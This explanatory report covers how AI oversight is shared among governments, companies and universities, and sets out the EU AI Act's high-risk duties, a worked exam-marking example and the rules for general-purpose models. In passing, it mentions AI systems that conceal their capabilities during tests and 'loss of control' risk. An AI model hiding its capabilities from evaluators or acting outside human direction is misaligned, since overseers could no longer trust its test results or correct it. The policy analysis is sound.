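# How governments, companies and universities share the work of overseeing AI

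## Why AI oversight is shared, and who does what

AI oversight means setting requirements for artificial intelligence systems, checking whether the systems meet them, and stepping in when they do not. Legislatures and regulators write and enforce rules, companies test the systems they build or buy, and university researchers design many of the measurements. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* calls this arrangement polycentric, a term the political economist Elinor Ostrom developed for systems with several centres of decision-making, overlapping responsibilities and no final authority over the whole.

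Risk-based obligations are legal duties that grow heavier as the possible harm from a system or its use grows. A spam filter that misfiles a message wastes a minute of its user's time, while a program that ranks job applicants can keep someone from getting a job. A lawmaker who follows this approach leaves the filter alone and requires tests, records and human supervision for the ranking program, as the European Union does in its AI Act.

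Monitoring after release means collecting evidence of how a system behaves in real use, and acting on it. Software that reads chest X-rays may perform well when a hospital installs it and worse after the hospital changes its scanners. To detect the decline, someone has to keep comparing the software's readings with what doctors later find.

Shared tests let buyers and regulators compare the claims of different companies. If two firms each advertise transcription software that gets 95 percent of words right, but each measured this on its own recordings, a buyer learns little from the two figures. To compare the programs fairly, a tester has to run both on the same recordings and count errors the same way. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Some testers keep the tasks hidden so that developers cannot train their systems on them.

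An audit is broader than a benchmark. Someone outside the team that built a system examines the system, or the company, against stated criteria. The auditor may use benchmark scores as evidence, but must judge whether a requirement was met.

Among companies, the provider (usually called the "developer" in American documents) develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work. BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* gives the example of a deployer bank that buys another company's tool to detect fraudulent payments. A company that builds a system and also uses it has both roles.

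### What each party has and lacks

Companies hold nearly everything an overseer would want to examine, including the systems, the training records, the logs of what customers do, and the engineers who can interpret them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that companies alone produced 87 (91.6 percent) of the 95 notable models that the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025. Companies and universities produced five together, and universities alone produced one. Epoch picks its list by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so these figures describe prominent models rather than all models. Outsiders can also see less of these models than they once could. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as dataset size for several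 of their largest systems.

A company that sells an AI system gains from a good test result and loses from a bad one, so it is not a neutral judge of the system. Unless a rule prevents it, the company also chooses the test and decides what to publish.

No single company has the full picture either. BSA, a trade group for software makers, argues that a provider can assess the risks that arise in training a model, that a deployer best understands the risks that arise in use, and that each should answer only for what it controls. The group opposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, so its view of who should pay deserves some caution. Its point about what each company knows is sounder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of places that host no developer of the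 most capable models, makes a related point. A general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, but no single application reveals them all. A bank watching its fraud tool would not discover that the underlying model can also help an attacker break into computers.

Legislatures can impose duties on unwilling companies, regulators can fine them or order products off the market, and both have a public mandate to do so. Their weakness is limited access to information about AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with systems that companies use internally. To establish that a law covers a developer, a regulator needs facts such as the amount of computation used in training, but it has no authority to demand those facts until it has established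 that the law applies. New York's frontier-model law partly addresses this by requiring large developers of the most capable models to register by filing a disclosure statement with a state office, which they must renew every two years. California's equivalent, SB 53, has no register and relies on regulators to identify the developers themselves.

Specialists are scarce too. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI governance now relies on officials who know enough to talk credibly with developers but not enough to build a system, and this level of expertise starts to fall short as systems become more capable. Most of the officials involved also work for institutions whose main job is something else. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies that help govern general-purpose AI across the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed. Close to four in five existed before they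 took on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. The survey recorded formal powers but not staff or budgets, so it cannot show how many of the 144 have the engineers they need.

University researchers usually do not sell the systems they study, and they know how to draw a sample, estimate an error rate and publish work so that others can repeat it. They have comparatively little computing power, as the single university model on Epoch's list suggests. But testing a model takes far less computation than training one, so their oversight work is limited more by access. They often have to study a commercial model from the outside, on whatever terms the company allows. Their independence is also limited. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite earlier research on how AI companies fund academic work, sponsor academic events and control the data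 and computing power that researchers need.

### Why no party can do it alone

A government that tried to oversee a model by itself would depend on what the provider told it. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and the usual remedy is compulsory disclosure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that disclosure can end secrecy but does not enable officials to judge what they receive, and that it helps even less if a system can conceal its capabilities during a test. If that is right, a regulator needs people who can test systems as well as the power to demand documents.

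Companies left to oversee themselves face a different limit, because each sees only its own part. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that the chain from model to computing power to application to deployment crosses borders, and that no organisation holds all of it. Incident reports, which tell an authority about serious harm from an AI system, are limited in the same way. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in the twenty jurisdictions requires one organisation to report on what lies within its own control. The same fault might appear in several companies' models, or hurt the same group of people through several deployers, and each report could look minor. None of the instruments in the survey creates a body to put the reports together.

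Shared tests are hard to fund because vendors can benefit from them without paying. Suppose a good benchmark costs $10 million to build and maintain, and would be worth $3 million to each of ten competing vendors, or $30 million in total. A vendor that paid for it alone would lose $7 million while its nine rivals used the result for free, so each does best to wait for another to pay. A vendor may still build a test for its own reasons, but it then has a strong incentive to choose tasks on which its product does well. Public funding or a fee spread across the industry avoids the need for one vendor to pay for everyone.

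Giving one regulator enough money and staff to do everything would still leave the risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses a wider definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Fast technical change, a knowledge gap between industry and regulator, and the concentration of resources in a few firms each make capture more likely, and all three are present in AI. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise seek advice from experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

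*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that interest groups can sway a regulator without bribery. It adds that universities, health care providers, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose from AI, so they, like AI companies, have reason to influence a regulator in their favor.

It is hard to establish how often capture happens. Tran and colleagues studied one possible channel, the written comments that anyone may send to a US agency about a proposed rule or a request for information. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proceedings at ten federal agencies. After excluding short comments, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, they extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For a given length, business comments contained less evidence, while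 those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were winning agencies over by overwhelming them with technical material, business comments should have contained the most evidence.

That is evidence against one account of capture, but it is narrow. The researchers left out reports attached to comments, which is one way a company might supply technical material, and they did not study private meetings or what the agencies did with the comments. Companies can also have influence without citing more sources. The researchers cite work by Yackee and colleagues, who found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

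### Law, standards and contracts

Governments, companies and universities have instruments of different force. Binding law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. Little binding law covers general-purpose AI, however. Of the 382 provisions that Schwab and colleagues identified, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those.

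A voluntary standard describes good practice, and each organisation decides whether to follow it. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department, published in 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For a hospital considering AI software that reads X-rays, "govern" would mean setting a policy and naming someone responsible. "Map" would mean working out which patients the software will affect and how it could fail them. "Measure" would mean checking error rates, preferably on the hospital's own patients, and "manage" would mean deciding which failures to tackle first and when to switch the software off.

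The hospital faces no penalty under the framework if it skips all of this. The framework also does not specify which organisation performs which function. When one company collects the data, another trains the model and a third sells the product, each can assume that one of the others has done the measuring.

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, but a large buyer can use them to achieve a lot. Schwab and colleagues found no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, yet the Japanese government's 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets, with verification before release and again after any major model update. A company that sells nothing to the Japanese state can ignore the guideline. Private buyers can also use purchase contracts this way, for instance to secure a right to error data.

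Ignoring guidance can have serious consequences even when the guidance is not legally binding. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued its 2026 guidance on AI as non-binding, but an expert reviewer told the survey team that a licensed institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

### How the duties fall on providers and deployers

Governments appear to hold AI developers and deployers about equally responsible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers about 1,000 laws, standards and policy documents from AGORA, an archive kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model labelled who proposed each document, who must comply with it, who enforces it and who monitors its effects. The documents give nearly identical attention to developers and deployers as parties that must comply. The Initiative interprets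 this as governments' view of how to allocate responsibility.

The measure is rough. Most of the documents come from the US federal government, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tended to find coverage wherever governance vocabulary appeared. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. A document can also discuss a party at length without requiring much of that party.

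Schwab and colleagues counted provisions instead, in a sample that excludes the United States and China, and found a similar balance for testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 43 assign the work to deployers and 40 to providers. Only three provisions assign deployers to assess systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole sector or society, and nearly all the rest assign this task to public authorities and providers. Within the sample, only EU law has a binding requirement already in force for providers to report serious incidents. Outside the sample, California's SB 53 also requires large developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents.

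Those required to carry out testing can usually do it themselves. Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Only two binding provisions, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. These counts come from legal texts, with one record for each section of a document, so they show where rules are concentrated, but not how strict they are or whether anyone follows them.

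Public evaluators have a further handicap. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, and only the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Union's rules on general-purpose models, has the power to act on what it finds. Elsewhere a government laboratory can discover a serious fault and have no means of making the provider fix it. A duty to test therefore reveals little about an arrangement until five more practical questions have answers:

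- Who sets the duty: a legislature, a standards body, a buyer or the company itself?
- Who produces the evidence, and do they gain from a good result?
- Who checks it, and do they see the underlying data or only a summary?
- Who can act on it, by ordering a repair, imposing a fine or taking the system out of use?
- Who pays, and does paying bring any influence over the findings?

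## The European Union's duties for high-risk systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. It leaves most checks before sale to the companies that build these systems. National authorities inspect systems already on the market, and private standards bodies write much of the technical detail. The main duties for high-risk systems have not begun, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, a few weeks before the first would have applied.

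### The four tiers

The Act has four tiers, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, labels unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal risk.

The Act bans practices in the top tier. A school, for example, may not use AI to read pupils' emotions from their faces unless it has a medical or safety reason. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers a general image generator if users can readily produce such images with it and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

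High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight. Transparency duties apply where people could mistake a machine or its output for something else. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image generators must mark the images as artificial.

The Act sets no specific duties for other AI systems, such as spam filters, but companies that build or use any AI system must take steps to help their staff understand it. The Act originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the European Parliament and Council judged that too heavy a burden for smaller firms.

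### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, one way for a system to count as high-risk is to meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that decides whether a lift's doors can close safely could qualify, and much of the AI in medical devices does.

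The European Parliament and Council narrowed this route in the Omnibus. They excluded components that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. They also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The other route to high-risk status is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the specific uses on the list count as high-risk. The Commission can change the list by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. In education, the list includes software that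 decides admissions, evaluates what pupils have learned, assesses which level of education suits them, or watches for cheating during exams, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism.

A provider whose system is on the list can still declare it exempt if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by school year;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
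- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

No system that profiles people qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work.

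The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, enter the system in an EU database and show the reasons to an authority on request. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. The public can still see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but the provider no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. An outsider who suspects a false claim therefore has less information to check, and the main safeguard is inspection at an authority's discretion.

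The scope of the exemption will depend on how it is interpreted. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls for a narrow reading, but one of its examples is surprisingly broad. In this example, a human supervisor of an online test suspects a student of cheating and asks a program to check whether the student's keystrokes and mouse movements fit known patterns of cheating. The Commission would exempt the program because it improves on a completed human activity. Yet the same guidelines describe evaluating a person's behaviour from personal data as profiling, which rules out any exemption. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

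### An example: software that marks school exams

Suppose a company develops software that reads pupils' written answers and proposes a mark for each. It plans to sell the software to a public school authority, which will use it for final exams. The company is the provider and the school authority is the deployer. Suppose also that the postponed duties have taken effect.

The company first has to decide whether the software is high-risk. The European Commission treats evaluation software as high-risk if the evaluation counts towards a final grade. This includes software that proposes marks for a final exam, but not a language app that corrects a pupil's pronunciation. Having a teacher confirm every mark does not change the classification, which depends on the software's purpose.

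The exemption does not cover the company's marking software either, because the software evaluates individual pupils and so does more than prepare for a decision. The exemption covers tools such as a calculator that averages marks already given by teachers, which is a narrow procedural task, or a program that checks a draft exam paper for ambiguous wording, which improves work that a teacher has finished. The company could not qualify by splitting the software into modules that each look harmless, because the European Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

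**Risk management.** The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the software against measures it has chosen in advance. The Act requires providers to consider effects on people under 18 in particular. The software might give low marks to correct answers in unusual wording, misread untidy handwriting, or give pupils from an ethnic minority lower marks than others for equally good answers.

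Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnic origin, which EU law normally does not allow to be used this way. The Act makes an exception if the data are strictly necessary for the test and no other data, including synthetic data, would work. The company must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers, so the school authority could run its own check, although it is not required to.

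**Documentation.** The company must describe the software's design, training data, tests and known limits in a technical file and keep the file for ten years. It must also tell the school authority, in written instructions, how accurate the software is and when it is likely to fail. The software must record events automatically so that an investigator can later reconstruct how it reached a mark. Small and medium-sized companies may use a shorter form for the technical file, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

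**Conformity assessment** is the check, before sale, that the software meets the Act's requirements. For exam marking, the company does this alone. It reviews its own quality management system and technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the label also found on toys and electrical goods in Europe. According to guidance from VDE, a German technology association, the company must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial change that it had not planned and documented in advance.

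**Registration.** The company registers itself and the software in the EU database. The school authority, as a public body, must also register its use of the software. It may not use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered.

**Human oversight and logs.** The school authority must assign people with the training and authority to supervise the software, and the software must let them override or stop it. The supervisors also need to know about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. An examiner given thirty seconds to approve each proposed mark would have little chance to override the software, and the Act does not specify how much time is enough. The authority must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell pupils that it uses the software in decisions about them.

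**Rights assessment.** Before first using a high-risk system, a public deployer must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The school authority describes how it will use the software, which pupils it will affect, what could harm them, who will supervise it and how pupils can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the result. Much of this overlaps with the assessment that data protection law already requires, and the European Parliament and Council now let deployers refer to that assessment or include parts of it. The AI Office must also provide a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool to fill it in. That will save work, but staff could end up completing the form without much thought about their own pupils.

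Once the software is released, Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse evidence of how it performs throughout its life, following a plan in the technical file. A sensible plan might have experienced examiners re-mark a random sample of scripts each year, without seeing the software's marks, and compare the results by school and by group of pupils. The company would need the school authority's cooperation, since the authority holds the scripts and knows which marks its teachers changed. The Act does not set a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

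The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for these monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers design monitoring that suits their organisation. But two companies selling marking software could then measure errors differently, making it hard for an authority to compare their results.

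### When the software causes harm

Suppose that on 1 June the school authority discovers that, since a recent update, the software has been giving pupils from an ethnic minority lower marks for equally good answers. EU law prohibits racial discrimination in education, and the Act counts a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights as a serious incident. The other serious incidents are death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

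The school authority must tell the company at once and also inform the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the company, the school authority takes on the company's reporting duties. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidance, a company counts as unreachable if it fails to answer within 24 hours.

*Article 73*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the company to report the incident as soon as it establishes that the software caused it or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the company or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Counting from the school authority's discovery, the deadline would be 16 June. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several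 member states. Such an infringement could occur if schools in several countries had installed the same update. A company that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

The company then investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the software in a way that could hide the cause. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the report, until 23 June in this example, to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and notify the Commission.

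None of these steps corrects a pupil's mark. If universities allocate places in mid-June, the school authority would need to have examiners re-mark the scripts without waiting for the company's report. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but pupils would have to get new marks through the school authority's own appeals procedure.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. Because national authorities report every serious incident to the Commission, the Commission could in principle connect small failures in different countries, but Article 73 does not require it to.

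Recognising an incident is a harder problem. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), an academic analysis of the rules, warns that different people will struggle to apply the threshold for a serious incident in the same way. A death is easy to identify, but one unfair mark looks like an ordinary error, and discrimination may appear only when someone compares thousands of marks. A company that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report, so a low count could mean either that the software is safe or that the company did little monitoring.

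### Who checks, and when

An outside organisation, which the Act calls a notified body, has to assess some high-risk systems before they are sold. A national authority designates the notified body, which must be independent of the provider, as Marcelin explains. Whether a system needs this assessment depends on its use and, for biometrics, on whether the provider followed official standards.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
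|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including exam marking | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the relevant standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems whose provider has not done so | A notified body |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Systems in seven of the eight listed areas need no outside check before sale. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, sets this rule for software used in school exams, in assessing asylum applications and in helping judges research the law.

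A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical file, then continues to supervise the quality system. The provider pays the notified body and can usually choose which one to hire. A strict notified body could lose customers to a lenient one, so the arrangement depends on the national authorities that designate these bodies and can withdraw the designation. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

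Market surveillance authorities check systems after they go on sale. They can demand documents and training data, and source code if other evidence is not enough. They can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and they can reclassify a system whose provider wrongly claimed an exemption. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so the school authority in the example might face no fine. If the company had also developed the general-purpose model inside its marking software, the AI Office would supervise the company instead.

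The enforcement powers are broad, but many countries were slow to name the authorities that would use them. Member states had to do so by 2 August 2025. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries. Marcelin also cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because so much of the work falls to national authorities.

Anti-discrimination agencies and other rights bodies can also obtain a system's documentation. Under the Omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the company if necessary. They can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

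### Who writes the technical detail

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define that level for exam marking. It leaves these details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint AI committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to it, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. This favours companies that can spare staff for years of meetings.

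Following a standard is voluntary but brings a legal advantage. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). If the marking company follows such a standard for testing accuracy, an authority that objects has to show why the result still breaches the Act. A company that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough.

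Providers that follow standards can also sometimes avoid an outside check. A maker of biometric systems can assess them itself if it fully applies the standards. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following standards. The European Parliament and Council kept that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided that standards or the Commission's own specifications cover all the Act's requirements.

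Critics object that some of these technical choices are political. A standard on marking software might have to address how much a provider may let error rates differ between groups of pupils, which statistics alone cannot settle. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it examined worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society groups had far fewer seats. The standards also usually cost money to read, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2024 toy safety case that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

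Supporters reply that engineers in industry know which tests are practical, and that elected legislators have already set the requirements that the standards must implement. The Commission decides whether to publish a standard's reference, and it can write common specifications itself if the standards are late or inadequate. An authority can also act against a system that meets every standard but still endangers people.

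These controls address the concern that industry can rewrite the law, but they do much less about unequal participation. The Commission sees a draft after people whose employers will have to comply with it have worked on it for years, and rejecting it means further delay. Paying independent researchers and civil society groups to attend would help, because cost is one of the main things keeping them out.

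### Where companies can test

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed on. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act for breaches during the test, though it remains liable for any damage. It can use the authority's final report as evidence in its conformity assessment. By 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, each country must have at least one sandbox running or share one with other countries. The European Parliament and Council also allowed the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms.

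Spain opened a pilot early, and in 2025 its government selected twelve high-risk systems for it, in fields such as biometrics, employment, essential services and medical diagnostics. A regulator can learn a good deal from such a pilot about what companies find difficult, but providers that volunteer for scrutiny are probably not typical.

Companies can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan, and in most cases the people involved must give informed consent. Companies must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The marking company could run its software on real scripts while examiners set the marks that count. The Omnibus opened such testing to products like lifts and medical devices. It also lets member states create their own schemes for products under separate safety regimes, which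 include cars, aircraft and now machinery.

The EU and national governments jointly fund a third resource, the testing and experimentation facilities, which started in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million. These networks of laboratories and test sites cover health, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. They serve companies with a product close to market, and small firms can get subsidised access. A start-up can test a weeding robot on a working farm that it could not afford to set up itself. None of the facilities covers education, so the marking company would have to use a national sandbox or arrange a trial with schools.

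### The delay

The Omnibus delayed the start of the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for safety components and regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

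Article 73, on serious incidents, kept its date of 2 August 2026 when other provisions were postponed, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page shows. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until the new dates, so it is unclear which systems a provider would have to report on before then.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for waiting: the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity. Companies would have had to guess how to comply, at a higher cost than legislators had expected, and some might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. The Commission had also missed deadlines. Its guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, but it didn't publish even a draft until May. A company that needed a notified body might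 have found none to hire, and then could not have legally sold its product even if it was safe.

Those are good reasons to postpone duties that depend on standards or notified bodies, but weaker reasons to postpone the others. A school authority can train supervisors, keep logs and consider its pupils' rights without a European standard on accuracy. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about fundamental rights and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Until December 2027, a pupil whose exam is marked by software has to rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law and the school's own rules.

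The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. The sixteen-month delay therefore lets more systems enter the market under the old rules and gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes. Systems for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so the school authority's software must comply by then. The Act sets no such deadline for a product made only for private schools.

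Legislators removed one incentive for further delay. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have started once standards and other support were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Companies with staff on the standards committee could therefore have gained time if the committee worked slowly. The final text fixes the dates whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them or persuade the EU to amend the law a second time.

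## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's risk tiers classify a system by its use, which works poorly for a general-purpose model used in thousands of products. The Act therefore places separate duties on the companies that develop such models. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them when it delayed the rules for high-risk systems. No authority could enforce them until a year later, when, as Tech Policy Press notes, the Commission gained powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission supervises the models through its AI Office, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

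### Two levels of duty

The lower level covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the provider must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models can skip the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

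The higher level adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure. To estimate the number for a language model, engineers multiply its parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes in training, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

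6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, slightly above the threshold.

The provider does this calculation itself. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities or how many people use it.

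A provider at the higher level must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft and tampering. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules at either level.

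### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. No European standard for general-purpose models existed when the duties began, so the Commission arranged for a Code of Practice instead.

Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, led the work and wrote the text. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the law professor Alexander Peukert. From September 2024, about 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities, civil society groups and copyright holders contributed through four working groups. The experts published three drafts before the final text. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces their introduction to the third, in which they promised another round of changes based on feedback. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after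 the deadline in the Act.

Companies had less control over the code than they have in the committee that writes standards for high-risk systems, but they still had an advantage. Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory objected that civil society groups had no comparable access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since providers know best which tests they can run on their models, and a code that none of them signed would have achieved little.

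### Who signed, and what signing changes

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft and IBM also signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers.

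Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the code. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show that its own methods are adequate. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Christoph adds that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

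Signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards provide, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's option to give the code general validity throughout the EU. The Commission must now publish an assessment of whether the code covers the legal duties.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

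Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must test it and also have independent outside evaluators test it. The code makes two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

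The company chooses the evaluators and normally pays them, so they have the same reason to be lenient as notified bodies do. A second requirement partly offsets this incentive. After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, and must not sue them for research done in good faith.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

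| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines resemble those for high-risk systems, but the cybersecurity category is new and suits models that can carry out attacks themselves.

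### From a request for information to a fine

If the AI Office suspects that a company has understated how much its new model could help someone attack a power grid, it can first ask for the company's test results and any other information it needs to judge compliance. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

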